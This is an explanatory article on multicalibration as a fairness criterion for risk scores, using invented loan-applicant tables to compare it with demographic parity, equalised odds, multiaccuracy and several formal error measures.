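# Multicalibration as a fairness criterion, and how it compares with demographic parity and equalised odds

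## Risk scores, calibration and two parity rules

Multicalibration is a fairness criterion for models that score people, for instance by estimating how likely a borrower is to repay a loan or a defendant is to reoffend. A model meets the criterion if, among people with the same score, the predicted probability matches the share for whom the outcome occurs, and this holds within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. Two other criteria, demographic parity and equalised odds, compare the decisions that different groups receive. An example with 200 invented loan applicants is enough to show that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still do badly on both of these.

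### Scores, outcomes and thresholds

A *predictor* is a function f that takes the recorded facts about a person and returns a *score*, the probability that some outcome will occur. The *outcome* is written Y. For a loan, Y = 1 if the borrower repays and Y = 0 if the borrower defaults. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give courtrooms, online advertising and medical diagnosis as places where such scores are used, and note that the score is often an input to a larger decision. A judge may read it before setting bail, or a doctor before choosing a treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, most of the fairness literature is about uses like these, where an algorithm helps to distribute benefits and burdens, and much less of it is about search engines or translation.

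Someone has to decide what counts as default before it can be recorded as a yes-or-no outcome, Y, and a different definition would give a different Y. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses credit data from the US Federal Reserve in which a person counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on any one account, or after picking up a public-record item or a new collection-agency account.

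It also matters which outcome is coded as 1. In lending, Y = 1 naturally stands for the good outcome, whereas in bail tools it usually stands for a new arrest. A "false positive" therefore means something quite different in the two settings, which the same chapter calls a frequent source of confusion. In the loan example below, Y = 1 means the loan was repaid.

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members for whom Y = 1. If 56 of a group's 100 applicants would repay, its base rate is 56%.

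To turn scores into loan decisions, a lender picks a *decision threshold* t and accepts the applicants who score above it. D = 1 means acceptance and D = 0 means refusal. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without it has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the sensible rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is 10% or more.

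The same calculation applies to lending. If a bad loan and a wrongly refused customer cost the same, the threshold for the chance of repayment is 0.5, which is probably too low for a real bank. Barocas and his co-authors assume, for illustration, that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan then breaks even only when the chance of repayment reaches 6/7, or about 0.857.

### Calibration

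Meteorologists have long checked their forecasts for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, on 60% of the days given a 60% chance, and so on for every probability the forecaster announces. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) plots the share of wet days against the announced probability, so a well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. If only 20% of a forecaster's "30%" days are wet, the point for those days falls below the diagonal, and a listener might do best to treat that forecaster's "30%" as 20%.

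For a predictor f, the condition is

Pr(Y = 1 | f(x) = v) = v, for every score v that f returns.

In words, among the people who score v, a share v have Y = 1. The condition makes sense only for scores meant as probabilities. Body mass index is also a score, and a doctor could treat everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes, but a body mass index is not a probability.

Calibration lets people take a forecast at face value. Suppose being caught in the rain without an umbrella has a loss of 0.9, and carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1. Gopalan and Hu point out that someone whose only information is a calibrated forecast should carry the umbrella at 10% and above, just as if the forecast were the true chance of rain. Without calibration, this fails. If a forecaster announces 5% on days when it rains 15% of the time, a listener who trusts the forecast leaves the umbrella at home. The average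 loss is then 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, compared with 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 for carrying it.

Still, calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30 of every 100 days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Dawid makes this point about anyone who repeats the long-run frequency. A second forecaster announces 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they are far more useful for planning. On a day when the second forecaster announces 60%, the two forecasts differ by 30 percentage points, yet neither is a mistake, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

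A calibrated score of 0.8 means that four in five of the people who score 0.8 will repay. *Classification* warns against mistaking this for an inner 80% chance that a particular borrower will repay. Dawid went further and thought that forecasters need not concern themselves at all with a "true" probability of rain on a given day.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Both parity rules apply to the decision D. *Demographic parity* holds when the lender accepts the same share of each group:

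Pr(D = 1 | group A) = Pr(D = 1 | group B).

Demographic parity does not depend on whether applicants go on to repay. Requiring exactly equal acceptance rates is demanding, so people often allow some difference. One version requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, a ratio that some authors connect with the "80% rule" in American discrimination law.

*Equalised odds* brings the outcome back in. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it, and for two groups and a yes-or-no decision it comes to

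Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, group A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, group B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Setting y = 1 gives the *true positive rate*, which is the share of people the lender accepts among those who would repay. Setting y = 0 gives the *false positive rate*, which is the share it accepts among those who would default. Equalised odds holds when both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues also define a looser rule, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups.

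Equalised odds allows a lender with perfect foresight to accept every applicant who will repay and nobody else, because each group then has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, whatever its base rate. Demographic parity forbids this when base rates differ, because each group's acceptance rate would equal its base rate. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity.

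Calibration, by contrast, applies to the score. Anyone who knows the scores and the outcomes can check it before the lender has chosen a threshold, and moving the threshold afterwards can neither repair nor damage it. Selection rates and error rates do not exist until there is a threshold, and they can change when it moves. (Hardt and colleagues do give a version of equalised odds for raw scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues have a related condition on average scores, but the usual form is about decisions.)

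### One calibrated score, two groups

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 people score 0.8 and 40 score 0.2. In group B, 20 people score 0.8 and 80 score 0.2. The scores match repayment rates exactly in each group, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay and 20% of those who score 0.2 repay. The lender accepts everyone who scores above 0.5.

| Group | Score | Decision | People | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Share who repay |
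|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | accept | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| A | 0.2 | refuse | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| **A** | **all** | | **100** | **56** | **44** | **56%** |
| B | 0.8 | accept | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| B | 0.2 | refuse | 80 | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| **B** | **all** | | **100** | **32** | **68** | **32%** |

The base rates are 56% and 32%. Calibration holds without any error, for the 200 applicants together and for each group by itself. The lender's decisions nevertheless break both parity rules:

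| | Group A | Group B | Rule that needs the two to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60/100 = 60% | 20/100 = 20% | demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 48/56 = 85.7% | 16/32 = 50% | equalised odds |
| False positive rate | 12/44 = 27.3% | 4/68 = 5.9% | equalised odds |

The selection rates differ because three times as many people in group A as in group B score 0.8, so the lender accepts three times as many from group A. If it accepts 60 people from group A, it accepts 20 from group B, well below the minimum of 48 that even the relaxed 80% ratio would require.

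The true positive rates are more troubling, because they concern people who would all have repaid. A good borrower gets the loan 85.7% of the time in group A and half the time in group B, even though nobody has lowered group B's scores. In group A, 48 of the 56 good borrowers score 0.8. In group B, 16 good borrowers score 0.8 and another 16 score 0.2, because 80 people have the lower score and one in five of them would repay. On the recorded facts, the lender cannot tell those 16 low scorers from the 64 who would default.

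In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay it, so the lender bears at least part of the harm from group A's higher false positive rate. The same rates would be much worse in a bail tool. If Y = 1 stands for a new arrest and D = 1 for detention, a false positive is a person the court detains who would not have been arrested again.

The standard false positive rate divides the number of defaulters the lender accepted by everyone with Y = 0, which gives 27.3% in group A and 5.9% in group B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the wrong total, everyone *predicted* to have the trait. That definition gives 20% in both groups, since 12 of the 60 people accepted in group A defaulted, as did 4 of the 20 accepted in group B. These equal figures reflect only the calibration of the score, because everyone the lender accepts scores 0.8 and so one in five of them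 defaults in either group.

With this score, moving the threshold satisfies both parity rules only if the lender accepts everyone or refuses everyone, which serves no useful purpose. Any threshold from 0.2 up to just below 0.8 produces the same decisions. With a lower threshold the lender accepts all 200 people, and with a higher one it accepts nobody. A lender who feared defaults enough to set the threshold at 6/7 would therefore satisfy demographic parity by refusing everyone.

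Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

The table simplifies real lending in at least two ways. A real lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the "refuse" rows would be partly guesswork. The table also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. *Classification* notes that this is often false. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in, and the student may then stay.

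The example checks calibration in just two groups, which do not overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) extended the requirement to every group that a chosen class of computations can identify. They posted their paper in November 2017 as *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* and published it the next year as *Multicalibration*. Working independently, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) extended parity rules to very large collections of subgroups in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, first posted in the same month. They describe multicalibration as the calibration analogue of their own definitions.

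## Why calibration has to hold at every score and inside subgroups

A lender's scores can be arbitrary, and can underrate good borrowers by giving them their group's average, even if the scores pass checks that are easier than calibration at every score in many overlapping groups. These easier checks include testing only whether each group's average score is right, testing calibration in a few broad groups, and testing one attribute at a time.

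### When only the average is right

*Multiaccuracy* holds when the average score in each group of a chosen collection matches the share of members for whom Y = 1, whatever happens at particular scores. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, write the condition as

E[c(x) · (Y − f(x))] ≈ 0, for every group c in the collection,

where c(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. A score that is too high for one member can therefore make up for a score that is too low for another.

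Suppose that each person in a group of 100 has a true chance of 1/2 of repaying a loan, meaning that half of the people with the same recorded facts would repay. A predictor gives 50 of them a score of 1 and the other 50 a score of 0. The average score is 0.5 and about 50 people repay, so the predictor passes a test of average accuracy. Yet only about 25 of the 50 people with each score repay. Unless the lender accepts or refuses everybody, half of the group gets loans and the other half does not, even though everyone has the same true chance of repaying. The example comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, where it is the main reason given for requiring calibration as well as average accuracy. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) use a two-person version in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* to prove that multiaccuracy does not imply multicalibration.

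Gopalan and his co-authors found that a small addition is enough to rule this predictor out. It weights each person's error by that person's score:

E[c(x) · f(x) · (Y − f(x))] ≈ 0.

In the example, people with a score of 0 add nothing. People with a score of 1 have an average error of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the average over the whole group is −0.25 when it should be zero. The same condition limits how far scores can spread in any group. If it holds exactly, the group's average of f² equals its average of f · f\*, where f\* is the true chance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of f² is therefore no larger than the average of f\*². Multiaccuracy already makes the averages of f and f\* equal, so the scores cannot vary more than the true chances do, and people in a group where everyone has the same true chance must all get the same score.

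Another option is to combine multiaccuracy with calibration over the population as a whole. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, call multiaccuracy by itself "rather weak". They construct a case in which some rule in the collection has a correlation of 1/2 with the outcomes, yet no reprocessing of a multiaccurate score correlates with them at all. If the score is also calibrated overall, predicting "yes" whenever it exceeds 1/2 does at least as well as the best rule in the collection.

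That is a large gain for learning theory, but it does not solve the fairness problem. In the invented figures below, each group's average score is correct and the score is calibrated for the 200 applicants as a whole.

| | Repay among those who score 0.8 | Repay among those who score 0.2 | Average score | Share of all who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.5 | 50% |
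| Group B | 35 of 50 (70%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.5 | 50% |

A score of 0.8 is too low for group A and too high for group B. With the earlier threshold of 6/7, the lender would refuse all 200 applicants, including 50 people in group A who repay 90% of the time. Checking each score within each group reveals the error. The score-weighted condition also detects it, because the weighted error averages 0.03 in group A and −0.03 in group B instead of zero.

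### When everyone gets the group's average

A lender's scores can be calibrated at every value within groups A and B and still treat people badly. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, 56% of group A and 32% of group B would repay. Suppose the lender ignores everything except group membership and gives every member of A a score of 0.56 and every member of B a score of 0.32. Both scores are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts all of group A, including 44 people who will default, and refuses all of group B, including the 20 applicants who used to score 0.8.

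This can happen without anyone intending it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* gives the example of a community whose members are, on average, poor and unlikely to repay a mortgage. An algorithm trained to maximise the lender's returns may learn mainly to distinguish among other applicants, because that is more profitable, and assign everyone in the community the same low probability of repayment. Its qualified members then get no mortgages, which further reduces the community's already small number of borrowers. Gopalan and his co-authors call it "algorithmic stereotyping" when all members of a varied group receive similar predictions.

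It can also be deliberate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a bank that wants to turn away black applicants and scores people by zip code alone. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live where default rates are higher. As an invented example, suppose 70% of applicants from one such area repay. Half of them have steady incomes and repay 90% of the time, while the other half repay 50% of the time. A bank that requires a repayment probability of at least 6/7 scores everyone in the area at 0.7 and refuses them all, although it could have used its own files to pick out the half who repay at 90%. The bank loses profitable customers, so a lender interested only in money would not do this. The scheme closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, and calibration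 by race does not expose it.

Calibrated scores can be much more informative for one group than for another. In an extreme case from *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019), both groups' scores are calibrated, but everyone in one group has a score of 0 or 1, so the lender knows exactly who will repay. The other group's scores carry no information about its members.

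The remedy is to require calibration inside the group too. Suppose that 50 of 100 people are certain to repay, the other 50 are certain to default, and all of them get a score of 0.5. This is calibrated for the 100 together. Now suppose the lender can identify the 50 good borrowers in advance, say from their savings records, and calibration is required within that group as well. Everyone in it repays, so their only calibrated score is 1. The other 50 cannot also score 1, because then some people with that score would default. They must score 0, which is their own repayment rate. Requiring calibration on two overlapping groups is enough here to force the right score for all 100 people.

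Real borrowers are seldom certain to repay or default, so requiring calibration in one more subgroup will rarely determine every score the way it does here. But it does stop the lender from averaging that subgroup's outcomes with everyone else's.

### When single attributes look fine

An auditor concerned about subgroups might check calibration for one recorded attribute at a time. Suppose 1,000 applicants all receive a score of 0.6, with 250 in each combination of group (A or B) and home (urban or rural).

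| | Urban | Rural | Urban and rural together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 of 250 repay (80%) | 100 of 250 repay (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Group B | 100 of 250 repay (40%) | 200 of 250 repay (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| A and B together | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

The score of 0.6 is exactly right for group A, group B, urban applicants and rural applicants, but it is wrong by 0.2 in each of the four intersections. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 lends to all 1,000 applicants, including 500 who have only a 40% chance of repaying. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 refuses all 1,000, including 500 who have an 80% chance of repaying.

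A simple model can easily produce this. Many scoring models add a fixed number of points for each attribute. Here, living in a town goes with better repayment in group A and worse repayment in group B, so such a model cannot improve its predictions by using either attribute. Ordinary logistic regression on these two attributes, without a term for their combination, would give everyone a score of 0.6.

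Parity rules have the same weakness, which Kearns and colleagues named *fairness gerrymandering*. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates it with a system that gives positive decisions to 50% each of men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people. If the four combinations of gender and skin tone are equal in size, a system could do this by accepting every lighter-skinned man, every darker-skinned woman and nobody else.

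If scores are calibrated within every subgroup of a group, they are also calibrated for the group as a whole. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that demographic parity at the intersections guarantees parity for each single attribute, and the same arithmetic applies to calibration. If 80% of the urban members of A who score 0.8 repay, and 80% of the rural members who score 0.8 repay, then 80% of all members of A with that score repay.

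There are too many intersections to check them all reliably. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 full combinations, more than the number of applicants in the table. Most combinations would contain one person or nobody, and one person's repayment rate is almost no evidence of whether a score is calibrated, so an auditor also needs a minimum group size.

### What the reader of a score gains

The main argument for checking calibration at every score and inside subgroups, which Kleinberg and colleagues put in terms of incentives, concerns the person who uses the score. Suppose a loan officer learns that applicants with a score of 0.8 repay 90% of the time in group A and 70% in group B. The officer then has a good reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. If 80% repay in both groups, that reason disappears. In statistical terms, as *An Accounting Identity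 for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states, group membership then carries no further information about the outcome once the score is known.

Multicalibration extends this to every group in the collection. A score then "means the same thing" whichever of the groups a person belongs to, as Dwork and her co-authors put it. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) applies the condition to insurance, where the score is the premium. It shows that among policyholders who pay the same premium, gains and losses then average out to zero for each value of a sensitive attribute, so no group subsidises another at that price.

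If a score means the same thing in each group on the list, a lender can also use one threshold for everyone. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts people at a given score only when more than half of the people in their group with that score repay. With the miscalibrated scores in the first table, a threshold of 0.75 would admit people from group B who repay only 70% of the time.

However, a single threshold does not give the groups equal repayment rates among the people accepted. Suppose the lender accepts 100 people from each group, all with scores of 0.9 or 0.6, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. In group A, 50 people score 0.9 and 50 score 0.6, so 45 + 30 = 75 of them repay. In group B, 20 score 0.9 and 80 score 0.6, so 18 + 48 = 66 repay. The threshold is the same for both groups, but more of the accepted people in group A score 0.9. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*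 (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows how to equalise such rates, among both the accepted and the refused, with decision rules that take group membership into account and may involve chance. These rules can treat people with the same score differently, although giving scores the same meaning in every group was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Which group gives a score its meaning?

The philosopher Lily Hu thinks the argument from meaning is overstated. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Hu imagines a tool that gives a score of 8, which stands for an 80% chance, to people in eight equal-sized groups. The percentages are the shares of each group for whom the outcome occurs.

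| | Male | Female | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age combined, but an 8 can still mean different things for Emily, who is white, 20 and female. Her chance is 80% as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman, and 70% as a white 20-year-old woman. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*: a person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one applies to that person.

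An auditor could add sex, and its combinations with race and age, to the collection, and Emily's score would then have to change. But Emily also has a job, an address and a medical history, and adding any of these might change her score again. Hu accepts that multicalibration may make predictions more accurate, but argues that it doesn't make scores mean the same for each individual unless someone has already solved the reference class problem. Hu calls a guarantee about the average member of a group "cold comfort" to the person being scored.

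Hu seems right if the claim is about Emily herself. But it is still true that someone who knows a person's score, and knows that the person belongs to a particular group on the list, has no reason to adjust the score. This more modest claim is useful because loan officers and judges often know such things, and it becomes more useful as the list grows.

### Why the list has to stop somewhere

The list of subgroups cannot include every possible set of people. One such set is everyone who scores 0.8 and goes on to repay. All of them repay, so 0.8 is wrong for them. The same problem arises for any score strictly between 0 and 1, so a predictor could be calibrated on every set only by giving a 1 to everyone who will repay and a 0 to everyone who will not.

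No lender could have picked out that set beforehand, which suggests a limit on which groups calibration should cover. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* describes an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than its scores. Perhaps the learning algorithm overlooked potential it could have detected, or perhaps the group's members were just lucky. Under the proposed test, the predictor should have been calibrated on the group if an efficient computation could have identified that group from the data available at the time.

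The demand is less extreme, though still severe, if the list includes only groups that recorded facts can define. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, note that if the groups shrink to individuals, only the "Bayes optimal" predictor qualifies. This predictor gives each person the true chance of repaying for people with exactly the same recorded facts. It does not foresee who will repay, but learning it would take reliable data on every combination of facts, which a lender with a limited number of past loans does not have.

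Even the Bayes optimal predictor gives the same score to people whose recorded data are identical. If the lender in the four-way example had never recorded where applicants live, 0.6 would be the best available score for everyone in groups A and B, including the rural members of B, who repay 80% of the time. If the lender knew only whether applicants belong to the disadvantaged community, the only calibrated score it could give that community's members would be their average repayment rate. Asking about income or savings might separate the good borrowers from the rest, but multicalibration does not require the lender to ask.

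## The definition of γ-multicalibration

A predictor is γ-multicalibrated if, in every group in the collection and at every score, the share of people for whom Y = 1 is within γ of the score. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, write the condition as

|E[Y | f(X) = v, X ∈ G] − v| ≤ γ, for every group G in the collection and every score v.

Here X stands for the recorded facts about a randomly chosen person, and E[Y | f(X) = v, X ∈ G] is the average of Y among the members of G who score v. Since Y is either 1 or 0, this average is the share of them for whom Y = 1. The members of a group who receive the same score form a *cell*, so the formula compares each cell's outcome rate with its score. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, a score that is too low counts as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

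In the earlier table, people who score 0.8 repay 90% of the time in group A and 70% in group B, and all four cells are off by 0.1. The predictor therefore meets the condition for γ = 0.1 and fails it for γ = 0.05.

A predictor fails if even one cell exceeds the limit, because errors are not averaged across cells. Whether it passes also depends on which groups are in the collection. For the 1,000 applicants who all scored 0.6, the smallest γ the predictor can meet is 0 when the collection contains only groups defined by a single attribute, and 0.2 when it also contains the four intersections.

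The tolerance applies to each cell separately, so repayment rates at the same score can differ by up to 2γ between two groups. With γ = 0.05, people who score 0.8 may repay 85% of the time in one group and 75% in another. The condition also keeps each group's average score within γ of its base rate, because the error in the average is a weighted average of the errors in the cells.

Cherian and Candès allow scores to be "potentially binned". Without binning, a model that gives one applicant 0.7312 and the next 0.7313 would produce almost as many cells as people. Auditors therefore often sort scores into intervals, say from 0.7 to 0.8, and compare the outcome rate in each interval with the average score there. But errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half the people in the bin score 0.72 and repay 78% of the time, while the other half score 0.78 and repay 72% of the time. The average score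 and the repayment rate are both 0.75, so the audit finds no error, even though the people with the lower score repay more often.

### The 2017 definitions

The original definition, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, is looser. It also uses α for the tolerance and γ for the minimum share of the population that a group must have. Later work often keeps these symbols. For example, *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* sets α = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, which requires calibration to within one percentage point in groups that make up at least 0.1% of the sample. A reader who mistook γ for the tolerance would think the requirement was ten times stricter.

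In the 2017 version, a predictor is *α-calibrated* on a group if one can set aside at most a share α of the group so that, among the remaining members at each score, the average true chance is within α of that score. It is *α-multicalibrated* if this holds for every group in the collection. The same α limits both the share set aside and the error allowed among the rest. With α = 0.05 and a group of 1,000 people, the scores of up to 50 members can be wrong by any amount, but among the others, the average true chance at each score must be within five percentage points of that score.

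The reason for the exemption becomes clearer in the version with bins, *(α, λ)-multicalibration*. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 1/λ bins of width λ. For every group S, and every bin that holds at least αλ|S| of its members, it requires

|Σ (f(x) − f\*(x))| ≤ α · (number of people in the cell),

where the sum runs over the people in the cell and f\* is the true chance. With α = λ = 0.1 and a group of 1,000, there are ten bins, and the condition ignores any bin with fewer than 10 members. Ten such bins could hold fewer than 100 people between them, which is the share α that the first definition sets aside. Giving everyone in a bin the bin's average score then moves each score by at most λ, and the resulting predictor is (α + λ)-multicalibrated. In this example α + λ is 0.2, a weak guarantee, so an auditor who wants a strong one needs narrow bins as well as a small α.

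The people set aside could be the ones who most need protection. With α = 0.05, for example, they could be 50 good borrowers in a poor community of 1,000. If the collection also includes those 50 as a group, at most two of them can be set aside.

Another difference is that the 2017 definition compares scores with true chances, while Cherian and Candès compare them with outcomes. For a whole population the two agree, because the expected outcome rate in a cell is the average true chance of its members. For a limited number of past loans, the outcome rate can differ from that average by luck. The 2017 paper argues that in a large enough group, a predictor within α of the true chances will very probably be within 2α of the actual outcomes.

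Both definitions measure the error relative to the number of people in the cell, because a limit based on the whole population could let a very inaccurate predictor pass. Suppose the limit were 1% of a population of 10,000, so the errors in one cell could add up to 100. A predictor could use 100 different scores and give each to 100 people. Nobody's error can be larger than 1, so no cell's total could exceed 100, and the predictor would pass even if it gave 0.99 to people who never repay. With a limit of 1% of the cell, the errors of those 100 people can add up to no more than 1.

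### Which groups the collection contains

A predictor that is multicalibrated on a collection of groups is also multicalibrated on any subset of that collection, so adding groups can only strengthen the guarantee and make the condition harder to meet. If the whole population is the only group, the condition reduces to ordinary calibration with a tolerance.

The simplest collection of groups is a list. In an audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Cherian and Candès used 58 groups formed by intersecting race, gender and age. They compared false positive rates, but the same list would work for calibration. A list makes clear which groups are protected, though it omits any that its author did not think of.

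An auditor can instead define groups by a rule. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give the example of African Americans aged 40 or over with a credit score above 700. The collection can contain every group that a simple kind of rule picks out. One kind in the 2017 paper combines four attributes, and might pick out people who rent, are under 30, have had one earlier loan and have no savings account. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 4,845 ways to choose four and 16 ways to answer them, so the auditor can define 77,520 groups without listing them. Another kind is a small decision tree, which sorts people by a short series of questions.

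The group of young renters is defined without any protected attribute. The 2017 paper describes this as a side benefit, because in some settings it is illegal to single out groups by sensitive attributes. However, a rule that uses only financial facts guarantees nothing about a racial group unless those facts happen to identify it. An auditor who cares about race has to put race into the rule, or at least into the data used for the audit, though the predictor need not use it.

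The most ambitious collection contains every group that an efficient computation could identify, which the 2017 paper defines as every group whose membership a polynomial-size circuit can compute. Requiring calibration on arbitrary random subsets of the population would be too much, because describing one takes about as many bits as there are people.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mainly by researchers at Meta, reports that practitioners often struggle to choose groups. They may not have decided which groups to protect, the definitions may change with law or policy, and some only want better predictions. The paper's method therefore takes a list of features, such as age and country, and aims for calibration on all the groups that can be defined from them.

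An auditor can also build the collection of groups by random sampling. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) start with the whole population, choose a feature at random, split the people at the median of its distinct values and keep one side at random. They repeat this until the group is close to a minimum size, typically about ten people, and add every group along the way to the collection. The auditor doesn't have to think of each group, but someone still has to choose the features, and two auditors with the same features may end up with different collections.

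### Summed and weighted errors

Many theoretical papers multiply by group membership where Cherian and Candès condition on it. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, define the error as the largest value of

|E[c(X) · w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))]|

over a set of group functions c and a set of score functions w. If c picks out one group and w picks out one score, the result is the gap in that cell multiplied by the cell's share of the population, so the same gap counts for less in a smaller cell.

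Different choices of w give several conditions discussed earlier. Setting w(v) = 1 for all v gives multiaccuracy, and setting w(v) = v gives the score-weighted condition. Using one w for each bin gives the usual binned form of multicalibration.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the product of c and w with a single *auditor function* c(x, f(x)), which takes the person's recorded facts and the score and returns a value between −1 and 1. It can therefore define a group that depends on both inputs, such as renters who score above 0.6 together with homeowners who score above 0.8. Błasiok and colleagues find this form more natural when the auditor functions are neural networks, since the score is then one more input.

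Another common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). For one group, it adds up the weighted errors at all the scores. The multicalibration error is then the total for the worst group:

max over G of Σ_v |E[1{X ∈ G, f(X) = v} · (v − Y)]|,

where 1{…} equals 1 for members of the cell and 0 for everyone else. Both Bharti and colleagues and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) use this measure. The sum also defeats the predictor that spreads its errors over 100 small cells, because the errors in those cells now add up.

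The same predictor can have very different errors on these scales. In the example with 200 applicants, each of the four cells holds a quarter of the people and is off by 0.1:

| Measure | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in a cell | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ECE of the worst group | 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Largest weighted error in a cell | 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Error in a group's average score | 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 | 0 |

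A published multicalibration error of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is named. Converting a guarantee from one measure to another can also require many more bins and a much stricter limit on the error in each. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* starts from a limit on the weighted error in each bin and replaces every score with the midpoint of its bin. With ten bins and a limit of 0.001 in each, the errors add up to at most 0.01, but moving the scores to the midpoints can add another 0.05. Reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) to about 0.01 takes on the order of 100 bins and a limit of about 0.0001 in each.

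A stricter variant adds up the largest group error at each score, even if the worst group changes from score to score. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) calls this the *swap* multicalibration error. It is always at least as large as the total error of the worst single group. Suppose group A's scores were wrong only at 0.8 and group B's only at 0.2, each with a weighted error of 0.025. The worst group's total would be 0.025, but the swap error would be 0.05.

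Weighted errors are convenient when group membership has not been recorded. Bharti and colleagues suppose that the auditor has a *proxy*, a rule that predicts membership from other information, and knows how often it is wrong. They prove that the group's true ECE is at most the proxy group's ECE plus the proxy's error rate, because each misclassified person can change the total by at most that person's share of the population. If the proxy misclassifies 4% of people and the proxy group's ECE is 0.03, the true ECE is at most 0.07. If the predictor is very accurate, a second bound can be tighter. It replaces the proxy's error rate with the square root of the product of that rate and the predictor's mean squared error.

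Guy and colleagues object to any use of binned ECE because they see an unavoidable trade-off between wide bins, which blur real differences between scores, and narrow bins, which are noisy. Their measure sorts a group's members by score and finds the interval of scores over which the differences between outcomes and scores add up to the largest total. It then divides that total by the standard deviation expected from chance alone if the scores were perfectly calibrated. For 100 people who all score 0.2, the standard deviation of their repayment rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. For 10,000 people it is 0.004, so a gap of 0.04 is one standard deviation in the small group and ten in the large one.

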